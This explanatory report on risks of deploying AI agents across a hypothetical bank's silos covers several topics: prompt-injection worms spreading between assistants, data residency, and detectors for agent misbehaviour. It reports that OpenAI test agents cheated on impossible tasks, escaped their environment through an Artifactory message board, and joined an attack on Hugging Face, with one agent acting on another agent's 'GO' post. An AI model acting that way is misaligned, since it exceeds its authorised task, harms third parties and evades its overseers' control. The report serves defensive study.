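Restricting commands prevented the damage in this test but barely reduced the spread, so a different harmful instruction could still have worked. The sandbox stopped both the damage and the spread because it discarded changes to the agent's settings at the end of each session. Zhang and colleagues checked 36 backup files and 14 active installations that users had published on GitHub, and none had this protection. People who publish their settings may be less careful than others, but the result suggests that few users switch the protection on themselves.

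Repairing infected agents helped much less in the researchers' projections. Even if operators repaired half of all infected agents in every round, between 37% and 58% would remain infected if each agent had five contacts. The same repair rate would end the outbreak if each agent had only one contact.

Assistants can infect each other without communicating directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of up to 12 people who exchanged ordinary reports and notes. Each person had an assistant with private memory that acted only on that person's requests. One poisoned document was enough to get the attack into an assistant's memory. The attack then appeared in the next document that assistant wrote and reached any assistant that read it. When the assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, a fairly recent OpenAI model, the attack spread to 60 to 80% of them in the larger groups, in chains of up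 to eight steps.

The experiment also varied how busy the groups were. Assistants received an average of 1.2 documents from other assistants in the quietest groups and 4.6 in the busiest. By the formula for R, an outbreak would require each document to infect its reader more than about 83% of the time in the quietest groups, compared with about 22% in the busiest.

This is a serious problem for a bank, because employees carry documents between silos as part of their work and network rules don't detect it. However, the main version of the attack relied on an outside service, run by the attacker, to put a fresh copy of the instructions into each new document. Strict egress control blocks access to that service, so the assistants have to reproduce the instructions from memory, and they lose parts of them at each step.

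### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

Agents can also reach each other through connections that nobody planned. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. Under the default settings of the coding tool mini-SWE-agent, two separate containers joined the same network, and a program in one could read a file in the other. Another tool, Harbor, gave each run its own network, and the same attempt failed.

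OpenAI's agents found a path of this kind in Artifactory, the package store through which they later escaped from their test environment. The best figures on how their behaviour spread are in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of AI models. OpenAI gave METR's investigators access for six days.

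On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents. One of them set up a message board in Artifactory that evening, and more than 50 others found it within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

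At most about 6% of the agents used the board, but most of those that did joined an attack that many recognised as outside their task. This resembles the handover experiment, where models rarely started harmful actions but often continued them. The comparison is imperfect because agents mostly found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so they were probably more willing to join than a random agent.

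An agent can mistake another agent's message for permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent paused after reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents read the board and declined to take part. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

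Many of the agents also started with the same problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. METR describes many of these tasks as impossible. So the test had already pushed hundreds of agents towards cheating before any of them communicated, and the board then gave them a common plan.

OpenAI later ran the models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, which the original test lacked, and their tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. The bank's agents would have similar safeguards and easier tasks, so an outbreak on this scale is unlikely there. But the bank might well give many agents the same faulty instruction.

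### One model in every silo

A common-cause failure is a single fault that affects several supposedly separate parts at once. A shared external model can cause one through an outage, an update that changes its behaviour, or a weakness that lets the same malicious email work on every department's agent. Separate databases, logins and networks do not help with an outage, because every silo depends on the same external service.

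Suppose an organisation has five silos, and the agent in each one fails in 2% of months. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five agents fail in the same month is 0.02 to the fifth power, or about once in 26 million years. If a single cause is behind every failure, all five fail together in 2% of months, or about once in four years.

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model for cases in between. It divides each part's failures into those with a cause of its own and those with a cause that strikes every part at once. The share that strikes every part is β:

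```
p = chance that one silo fails in a month = 0.02

chance that all five fail  ≈  β × p  +  ((1 − β) × p)^5
```

| β | Chance that all five fail in a month | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000000032 | 26 million years |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 417 years |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 42 years |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 8 years |
| 1 | 0.02 | 4 years |

Even if only one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, total failure becomes about 60,000 times as likely as with independent silos. The second part of the formula then hardly matters, so dividing the organisation into ten silos instead of five would make almost no difference.

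Dependence concentrates failures in fewer months but leaves their average number unchanged, at one silo failure every ten months for every value of β. At least one silo fails in about 9.6% of months if the silos are independent, compared with only 2% under full dependence, when they all fail together. An organisation that can move work or staff between departments should prefer the scattered failures. The difference matters less if its departments can't help each other.

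The model is crude because it assumes that any shared cause affects all five silos, never just some of them. It also needs a value for β, and there seems to be no published estimate for AI agents. An organisation could start to estimate β by recording, for each failure, whether the other silos had the same problem at the same time.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

A government order caused a failure of this kind in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the US and covered the company's own foreign employees. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, says Anthropic needed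 an export licence before giving any foreign person access.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. If the bank had run all three of its agents on Fable 5, it would have lost them all that evening, including the one that served only American clients. Buying the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft would not have helped, because their cloud services lost it too.

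The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that older models could find the same software flaws. The government allowed Mythos 5 back for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July.

The damage was probably modest. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies can have depended on it yet. Anthropic's other models kept working, and an organisation whose agents also ran well on one of them could have switched back. A similar order against a model that had been in use for a year would do far more harm.

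Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safety filter that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every customer got the filter at the same time, so the bank could not try it in one silo first and watch for problems, as it can when a supplier offers an old version alongside a new one.

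### Using several suppliers

The obvious remedy is to use models from more than one company. This should help most with lost service, since one company's outage does not normally stop another's models. It is less reliable against government action. The German broadcaster DW reported that the US had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A European bank with a second American supplier as a backup would have had some protection in June 2026, but the same government could restrict both suppliers.

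The beta-factor model gives a rough estimate of the benefit of using a second supplier. Suppose each of two suppliers fails in 2% of months. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 0.04% of months, a fiftyfold improvement over one supplier. If a tenth of each supplier's failures had a shared cause, both would fail in about 0.23% of months, still an almost ninefold improvement.

A second supplier helps less against mistakes, because models from different companies tend to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined cases in two large collections of multiple-choice answers where two models were both wrong. If two such models picked at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. The study found substantial agreement in models' errors, and more accurate models agreed more often. A bank that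 uses one company's model to check another's work should therefore expect the checker to miss more mistakes than its own error rate suggests.

The study can't give a value for β because it measured whether two models that were both wrong chose the same answer, not how often both were wrong. Answering exam questions is also quite different from deleting files, and newer models may differ from those of 2025.

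Manipulation can also work across models from different suppliers. In the AgentWorm trials, the same attacks worked at least 40% of the time on models from all five developers. An attacker who emails the same hidden instructions to every department could expect to succeed in several, even if each department used a different supplier. But some suppliers' models are more resistant than others, so using a resistant model in every silo would probably protect the bank better than using a different supplier for each.

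More suppliers can also mean more exits for data, depending on how the bank arranges them:

| Arrangement | Records that one supplier could receive | If one supplier stops |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier for all three silos | 2,080,000 | All three agents stop |
| A different supplier for each silo | 2,000,000, 50,000 or 30,000 | One agent stops |
| Two suppliers for every silo, one as a backup | 2,080,000 at each | Work continues if the backup works |

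Giving each silo its own supplier adds no new routes for data to leave a silo, because each agent still sends data to only one company. It also reduces what a single careless or compromised supplier could leak, but it requires three contracts and three sets of tests. The retail agent still stops working if the retail supplier's service stops.

A backup for every silo does that, but it means two companies can receive all of the bank's data. If each has the same small chance of a breach, the bank has roughly doubled the chance that one of them exposes its data. It also has a second address on every agent's allowlist, and Anthropic found with Cowork that approving an address can allow much more than anyone intended.

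The bank can avoid most of this by signing the contract and preparing the credentials, but blocking the second supplier's address until somebody declares the first one out of service. An unused backup may not work when it is needed, since instructions and tools that suit one model often need changes for another. Regular trials with invented records would reveal such problems without sending the second supplier any real data.

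## Keeping data inside a country or region

Each AI supplier the bank adds has its own data centres, subcontractors and home government, so the bank needs to know which countries its records pass through. The data residency promises that many organisations rely on often cover only part of the route a request takes.

The bank needs to find out where the supplier stores a record, where it processes it, who can open it from elsewhere, and whose courts can demand it. These can be four different places. A supplier might store a German customer's file in Frankfurt, run the model on it in Virginia, let an engineer in India open it to fix a fault, and receive an order for it from a court in California.

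### One request from the Frankfurt office

Suppose a clerk in Frankfurt asks the retail agent to summarise a customer's complaint about a fee and check whether the fee is legal. The bank buys the model through a gateway, a service that offers many models through one connection and forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen model. That company has promised to store customers' content in the EU. The complaint could end up in any of these places:

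| Place | What it receives | Does the storage promise cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The whole prompt and answer | Only if the gateway makes the same promise |
| Model server | The whole prompt, for as long as the model works on it | No, because running the model is processing |
| Prompt cache | Calculations made from the prompt, usually for minutes or hours | Only if the contract counts temporary copies as storage |
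| Misuse-monitoring logs | Prompts and answers, often for weeks | Often, but some contracts treat security logs separately |
| Support staff | Whatever they open to investigate a fault | No, because they can read a file in Frankfurt from another continent |
| Subcontractors | Whatever their part of the work requires | Only if the supplier holds them to it |
| Web search | The search query, which may include the customer's name | Usually not |
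| Other tools, such as a chat service | Whatever the agent sends them | No, because they have their own terms |

Suppliers keep misuse-monitoring logs to catch customers who use a model for fraud or hacking. OpenAI's standard API terms in 2025 allowed it to keep these logs for up to 30 days. Some customers can get zero data retention, under which the supplier does not routinely keep prompts and answers after handling a request. The supplier still receives each prompt in full, and zero retention doesn't determine which country the supplier runs the model in.

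An agent's web searches can send data outside the region, which is easy to overlook because the clerk never leaves the bank's software. When the agent looks up a rule about fees, it may put the bank customer's details into the query, even though the search doesn't need them. In 2025, Microsoft warned developers that queries sent to its Bing search tool left the geographic boundary that applied to the rest of its AI service. Google kept prompts and answers for 30 days when its customers connected a model to Google Search.

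### What the suppliers offer

Anthropic's API has separate settings for where the company stores data and where it runs the model. According to *Data residency*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, the storage setting also controls where the company performs supporting tasks such as converting images and running code. The model setting can be "us" or "global", the default, which allows any available location. A bank in Frankfurt that buys directly from Anthropic can therefore keep model processing in the US, but not in Europe. It would have to go through a cloud company such as Amazon to have the model run in the EU.

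Customers can choose the location for each request or set a default for a whole workspace. The workspace default is safer for the bank because it doesn't depend on every developer remembering to add the setting.

An agent's data can end up in more places than data from a single request. Anthropic lets customers run an agent's tools in a sandbox on their own servers, so the files the agent works on stay there. But Anthropic stores the agent's long-term memory and copies it to the sandbox for each session. The bank could move the sandbox to Frankfurt and still have notes about its customers on Anthropic's servers.

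Business customers on certain plans can restrict Claude to American servers, but Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* says that connected services such as Slack and Google Drive process data on their own infrastructure, possibly outside the US.

OpenAI also treats storage and processing as separate commitments. According to its *Data residency for ChatGPT*, OpenAI offers storage in a chosen country to eligible API customers and to new business and education customers. Some of the business and education customers can also have the model run only in their region, where OpenAI supports this. OpenAI defines the processing commitment as "GPU execution", the work done on the chips that run the model. The bank should ask whether it also covers steps on other machines, such as routing a request or checking it for misuse.

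Amazon's Bedrock service, which runs models from several companies, offers three routes. The customer chooses one by changing the start of the model's name:

```
anthropic.claude-...          only the region the customer calls
eu.anthropic.claude-...       any supported region within the EU
global.anthropic.claude-...   any supported region worldwide
```

The wider routes let Amazon send requests to less busy data centres. According to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, the global route is cheaper for some models, and not every model is available on every route. A developer trying to cut costs therefore has a reason to switch routes, and changing one word in a configuration file can be enough to send a customer's complaint outside Europe.

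*Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (HKU SPACE AI Hub, 2026) describes how difficult it can be to keep all processing in one region. A US-headquartered company wanted its engineers to use Claude Code with all model processing in London. Sending requests to London was not enough, because Bedrock might then have processed them elsewhere. The engineers who set this up ran into a limitation in the newest interface to the model and went back to an older one.

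New models also tend to become available through global endpoints before regional ones. When Google released a preview of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, its cloud customers could use it only through a global endpoint, which did not let them choose the processing region. In January 2026, Microsoft likewise left Anthropic's models outside the EU Data Boundary, its commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe, and turned them off by default in those customers' Copilot. An administrator who turned them on to get better answers would also have changed where the data went.

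### When remote access counts as a transfer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't require companies to keep personal data in Europe. Its Chapter V sets conditions for transferring the data outside the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. These are easiest to meet when the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, a finding that the destination protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Otherwise a company usually signs standard contractual clauses with the recipient. Since the Court of Justice's *Schrems II* judgment in 2020, it must also check whether the destination's laws would stop the recipient from honouring those clauses. The GDPR has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but regulators interpret them narrowly.

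The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains what a transfer is in its Guidelines 05/2021. There is one when all of these are true:

- The sender is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
- The sender transmits the data to another organisation or makes it available in some other way.
- That organisation is in a country outside the EEA.

Remote access meets the second condition. If the bank's supplier lets a sister company in India open the complaint on a Frankfurt server, the supplier has made a transfer even though the file stays in Frankfurt. If the bank's own clerk opens it during a business trip to India, there is no transfer, because the clerk isn't a separate organisation. The bank still has to protect the data during the trip.

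Ireland's data protection regulator applied the EU's data transfer rules when it fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025. TikTok stored its European users' data in Singapore and the US, but staff in China could open some of it remotely. The regulator found that TikTok had not shown that data opened from China had protection equivalent to the EU's. TikTok said it would appeal. A promise about where the data was stored would not have been enough, because the case was mainly about who could read it and from where.

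The Commission adopted an adequacy decision for the US in July 2023. It covers American companies that sign up to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a set of privacy commitments backed by limits on American intelligence agencies. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice in October.

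The framework could still be struck down despite that first ruling. The General Court assessed the situation as it was in 2023. In January 2025, President Trump removed the Democratic members of the US board that oversees part of the arrangement, which left the board without a quorum. The Court of Justice struck down both of the framework's predecessors, in 2015 and 2020. The bank should therefore agree standard contractual clauses with its American suppliers as a fallback, though it would have to reassess those too if the Court of Justice found fault with American surveillance law.

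### Whose courts can demand the data

American courts can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Europe. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to comply with a valid order for data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Congress passed the law while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland.

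Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order is not by itself a sufficient reason to hand over personal data, although another legal ground may apply. An American supplier with a server in Frankfurt could therefore face an American order to disclose a file that European rules forbid it to disclose. The CLOUD Act lets providers object in some such conflicts, but only when the conflicting law is that of a country that has an agreement with the US. Britain and Australia have agreements, and the EU was still negotiating one in 2025.

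Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He added that this had never happened. For most retail complaints, disclosure to American authorities is a much smaller risk than an email sent to the wrong address.

The European Data Protection Board doesn't regard hiring an American company's European subsidiary as in itself a transfer of data abroad. A transfer would occur if the subsidiary obeyed a foreign order to hand over the data. The bank has to consider that possibility when it chooses a supplier, because the GDPR allows it to use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees.

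Replacing the supplier also doesn't remove all American jurisdiction. The hypothetical bank has 50,000 advisory clients in the US and presumably an American branch. An American court might order that branch to produce records held in Frankfurt, whichever company runs the model.

### China's rules on volume and storage

The GDPR's transfer rules apply to any amount of personal data, while China's depend much more on volume. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle more personal data than a government threshold must store personal data in China. They generally need to pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad.

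Rules from March 2024 set the following thresholds for other companies. The count starts again each January.

| People whose data goes abroad in a year | What the company normally needs |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000, with no sensitive data | No special procedure |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000, with no sensitive data | A standard contract or certification |
| Fewer than 10,000, with sensitive data | A standard contract or certification |
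| More than 1,000,000, or at least 10,000 with sensitive data | A government security assessment |

Chinese law treats financial account details as sensitive. If the bank had a Shanghai office whose agent sent 500 complaints a day to a model abroad, each with a different customer's account details, the bank would reach the threshold for a security assessment in 20 working days. No single request would look unusual, so the bank would have to count the people whose details were sent abroad by all its agents. Staff records may be exempt if a company needs to send them abroad to manage its employees.

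China also forbids organisations from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or police without official approval. An American supplier in China could therefore face the same kind of conflict as in Frankfurt. A bank with offices in both places would probably need a separate model arrangement for each, because a single global one could not meet both countries' rules.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

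Customers can't easily check that contracts and settings are being followed, because they can't see what happens to a prompt after it leaves. The security company Dragos found a way to observe some of it. In November, its chief research officer, HD Moore, reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) on about two million prompts his team had sent to widely used AI services since July.

Each prompt contained its own fake secrets, such as web links, passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud. The keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that recorded every login. Since each secret appeared in only one prompt, its use showed that a person or program had read that prompt. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* says the team could trace each use to the exact prompt, model, gateway and privacy setting.

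The team also mapped the routes that requests took. Each request included the address of an image on Dragos's servers, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time of the fetch. The team also sent slightly faulty requests, which exposed the chain of gateways because each gateway wrapped the next one's error message in its own. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos could not identify.

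Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers were stealing data from three companies that run models for others. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one company during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred keys. The attackers tried some of the keys within hours, then searched for more credentials and attempted to create their own users.

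Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the company had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers copied requests at the point where the requests entered the company's systems. If so, a setting to delete prompts after processing could not have helped. In the other two breaches, the attackers stole some requests marked for zero data retention.

Data also leaked without a break-in. On an open marketplace for model access, sellers attracted customers with the lowest prices, switched on logging and read the prompts. One person, apparently on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in to a server remotely, typing each attempt by hand. One gateway had been passing some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers, but told Dragos that it had stopped.

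From July to October, a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the planted links in over half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models. Privacy settings did not prevent this, since the systems opened links in about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention. They also opened links in prompts sent to American companies that resell the lab's models. A customer could therefore choose an American host for a Chinese model and still have data from the prompt reach China.

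Moore did not name the lab in his report, but Dragos later identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which cites Reuters. MiniMax replied on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted and logged links from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of those links. It said it had stopped this on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the logged links, and found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders in the requests it checked, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), an article by the volunteer news site anoni.net.

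MiniMax's explanation fits most of the automatic visits, but not all of the activity was automatic. Someone posted a planted link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy. KBY Technologies takes this as evidence that someone had kept the full prompt, but a security log of complete links could also explain it. The people involved may have been investigating Dragos's complaint.

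The gateway OpenRouter responded by removing three companies and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each offering one model from one company. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that the tests did not show a breach of OpenRouter's own systems and that it removed some labels only as a precaution. OpenRouter is now checking network routes for signs that its suppliers forward requests to third parties. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has confirmed that the three removed companies were the three that attackers breached.

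The study probably underestimates how many people read prompts, because someone who copied a prompt without using its links or keys left no trace. A company may also open a link for a harmless reason, such as scanning for malicious websites, so a visit does not prove theft. The results come largely from gateways and resellers. Dragos considers it safer to send requests directly to the company that runs the model, though it saw some large American providers open links again after a request had ended.

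### Keeping readable data from the supplier

The Frankfurt office can use several technical measures against these risks, and they differ in what the supplier can still read or hand over.

| Measure | What supplier staff abroad could read | What a court could get from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Regional model servers | Everything, if they have remote access | Everything the supplier has kept |
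| Replacing names and numbers | Text without most identifiers | Text without most identifiers |
| Customer-held keys | Prompts during processing, but not locked stored copies | Whatever the supplier can still decrypt |
| Confidential computing | Very little, if the hardware holds | Very little, if the hardware holds |
| Open-weight model run by the bank | Nothing | Nothing, because the bank has no supplier for the model |

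Regional servers require the least change to the bank's software. They keep ordinary processing in the EU and make it easier to comply with the transfer rules. The bank may have to pay more, wait longer for new models and accept less spare capacity at busy times. An American model on a European server is also still subject to American decisions, as the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June showed.

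#### Replacing identifiers

The bank can replace names and account numbers before a prompt leaves, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. The harness keeps a table of the replacements in Frankfurt and puts the real names back into the answer.

```
original   Anna Keller, account 88213, disputes a 412.50 euro fee
sent       PERSON_1, account ACCOUNT_1, disputes a 412.50 euro fee
```

This works well for summaries, because the model can write one without the complainant's identity. It doesn't work when the task depends on identity, such as when the bank checks a customer against a sanctions list. Software can also miss a nickname or a misspelled surname. If each complaint contains ten identifiers and the software has a 99% chance of finding each one, about one complaint in ten would still contain a real identifier.

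The remaining details can also identify a customer. Suppose the bank removes every name but leaves dates of birth and postcodes. With 80 years of birth dates and 8,000 postcodes, there are about 234 million combinations for 2 million customers. If customers were spread evenly, more than 99% would have a combination that no other customer shared. The share would be lower in practice because customers cluster in cities and age groups, but replacing the date of birth with an age range would still be worthwhile.

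The data remains personal for the bank, which can reverse the replacement. In September 2025, the Court of Justice decided in *EDPS v SRB* that such data might not be personal for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. A well-disguised complaint might therefore fall outside the GDPR once it reaches the supplier. The bank would have to show that the supplier could not work out who the customer was, which is difficult for a free-text complaint about a divorce or an illness.

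#### Keys and protected hardware

Some suppliers encrypt stored data with a key that the customer controls. If the customer withdraws the key, the supplier can no longer read the stored copies, and a court that ordered the supplier to hand them over would get only encrypted files. But ordinary AI models need readable text. In its recommendations on transfers, the European Data Protection Board could not think of a technical measure that would stop a foreign government with excessive powers from accessing data in cloud services that need it unencrypted. The customer would also lose the stored data if it lost the key.

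Confidential computing is meant to protect the data while the model is working on it. The supplier runs the model in a part of the hardware that keeps its memory encrypted, so that the machine's own administrators can't read it. A request would go through these steps:

1. The protected hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result.
2. The bank's harness checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a version the bank has approved.
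3. The harness encrypts the complaint with a key that only the protected part of the machine can use.
4. The model processes the complaint there, and the machine encrypts the answer before sending it back.

If a supplier secretly added a program that copied prompts, the measurement would change and the harness would not send anything. An attacker who had broken into the supplier's gateway would collect only encrypted text, as long as the harness encrypted it for the protected hardware and not just for the gateway. Engineers at Phala, which sells such a service, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical requests on Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024. The larger obstacle is that the bank can't add this protection itself and needs the supplier to offer it for the model the bank wants.

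The hardware can also fail. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The risk comes less from a thief on the internet than from a supplier or government that controls the building. Approved software could also be designed to write prompts to an ordinary log, so the bank needs someone who can inspect the software. OpenRouter's list of recent security notices includes an incident report from Phala, so a customer should check the whole route and not only the protected chip.

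#### Running the model in-house

The bank can avoid the supplier's servers by running an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, on its own machines. The developer's nationality then matters much less for data residency. A Chinese model on a disconnected server in Frankfurt doesn't send prompts to China, whereas the same model used through an American reseller might. The bank still has to test how the model behaves.

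The cheapest complete machine in Dragos's examples, Nvidia's DGX Spark, costs $6,950, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件*. It is a desktop computer, so a bank with hundreds of clerks would need much more hardware and staff to maintain it. Dragos thinks that for most teams, only the most sensitive work justifies the effort. The Frankfurt office could use its own model for complaints that mention health and send questions about opening hours to an outside one. The software that sorts the requests would have to be reliable, because a mistake could send a sensitive complaint abroad.

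An organisation that runs its own model can also leave it open to the internet. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required a login. Some may have been test systems with nothing worth stealing.

Attackers quickly find badly configured model servers. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that Lenhard's security company, Vectoral, made to look like such servers. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and in four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Most requests checked which models and versions were available, and only about 6% of the addresses sent requests for a model to generate anything. Vectoral has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells fraud detection, but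 the speed is plausible, since attackers scan the whole internet automatically. A bank that moves its model in-house to protect customer data needs to put it behind its own network controls first.

### When the agent sends the data abroad

All these measures control where the model runs or what its supplier can read. A misbehaving agent can still send data abroad through its tools, even if the model runs on the bank's own servers. It might email a customer's file to a company in Singapore, or paste the complaint into an American search engine. The supplier would have kept its residency promise, but the bank would probably have a data breach. Under the GDPR, the bank would have to notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

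The bank can reduce this risk by adding countries to the labels that information-flow control uses. Each record gets a list of places where its data may go, and each tool gets a list of places where its operator may process data sent to the tool.

```
allow the call if every country on the tool's list is on the record's list

complaint     EEA
case system   Germany                  allowed
web search    Germany, United States   blocked
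```

This would also block a harmless search about the rules on fees, because the agent has already read the complaint. The harness could give the search to a separate agent that has not seen the complaint, or the clerk could write the query.

The lists are hard to keep accurate. A connected service may change its subcontractors, and an email address ending in ".de" can belong to a mailbox in the US. The bank therefore has to approve particular recipients and services instead of inferring the country from an address.

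A regional partition can limit other damage, but only if it also divides access. Suppose the bank stores the records of its 1,200,000 German retail customers in Frankfurt and those of its 800,000 French ones in Paris. If one login opens both databases, a failing agent can still delete all 2,000,000 records. If each country has its own login and agent, a failing French agent can delete only the 800,000 French records. Two databases in the same building, with separate logins and agents, would limit this damage equally well, but a fire there could destroy both.

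Keeping data in a region also does not protect it from a thief who operates there. An attacker can rent a server in Frankfurt in a few minutes. If an agent follows a hidden instruction to send the complaint to that server, the data is stolen without leaving the EU.

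## Detecting a failure and cutting off access

An agent can misuse the access it needs for its work, however the organisation partitions its data. The damage then depends on how soon someone notices and how completely they can cut off that access.

### Signals of abnormal behaviour

Suppose the invented bank's staff agent usually reads about 300 records a day. Reading 5,000 in an hour would be suspicious, and so would sending an email to an address that no personnel officer has used before. The order of actions can also be a warning, for example when the agent fails to log in and then searches configuration files for other passwords. If an officer asks about leave and the agent opens disciplinary files, it has gone outside its task, even if it reads only two.

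The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend establishing what is normal for each agent, and raising an alert or pausing the agent when its behaviour changes. They also recommend comparing what an agent says it will do with what it does. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a small model to detect plans that don't suit the task and plans whose steps are in an order that makes no sense. The model caught 86 to 92% of the failures in outside test sets and took 32 milliseconds per check, which is fast enough to run before an agent acts. *TrajAD* (2026) also covers endless loops and made-up tool inputs. It found that general-purpose language models struggle to distinguish abnormal runs from normal ones, so giving the logs to one of these models may not be enough.

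Much of the harm done with permitted access produces none of these signals. When the staff agent mentions an illness in a reference, it has read one file and sent one letter to the expected address. Anthropic's engineers warn that when a poisoned tool result causes an agent to leak data, the log records only a successful, authorised call, so they prefer to inspect tool results before the model receives them.

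### How well detectors work

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on recorded agent sessions, some of which attackers had manipulated. One detector, given only the names of the tools, the length of each response and a numerical fingerprint of the inputs, scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same type of detector scored 0.917 when given the text of the inputs and responses instead, because most of the attacks changed what the agent sent or received but not which tools it chose.

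The best of Zavrak's detectors caught 92.7% of the attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the harmless ones. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, it caught 64.3% and wrongly flagged 27.4%. Attacks that changed only a tool's input, such as one file path, were the hardest to find. Another of the detectors caught 36.8% of 57 such attacks. All these detectors examine a session after it has ended, so they can start an investigation but can't prevent the loss.

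False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from these percentages, because harmful sessions are rare. Suppose the bank's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, one of which is harmful. A detector with the better of the two results would probably catch it but also raise about 710 false alarms. Zavrak cites an earlier detector that flagged 66.7% of harmless sessions.

Checking single actions before they run can produce far fewer false alarms. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first has flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these error rates:

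| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

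People did much worse in a later experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than employees would be. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests, which fits the approval fatigue Anthropic had seen among its users.

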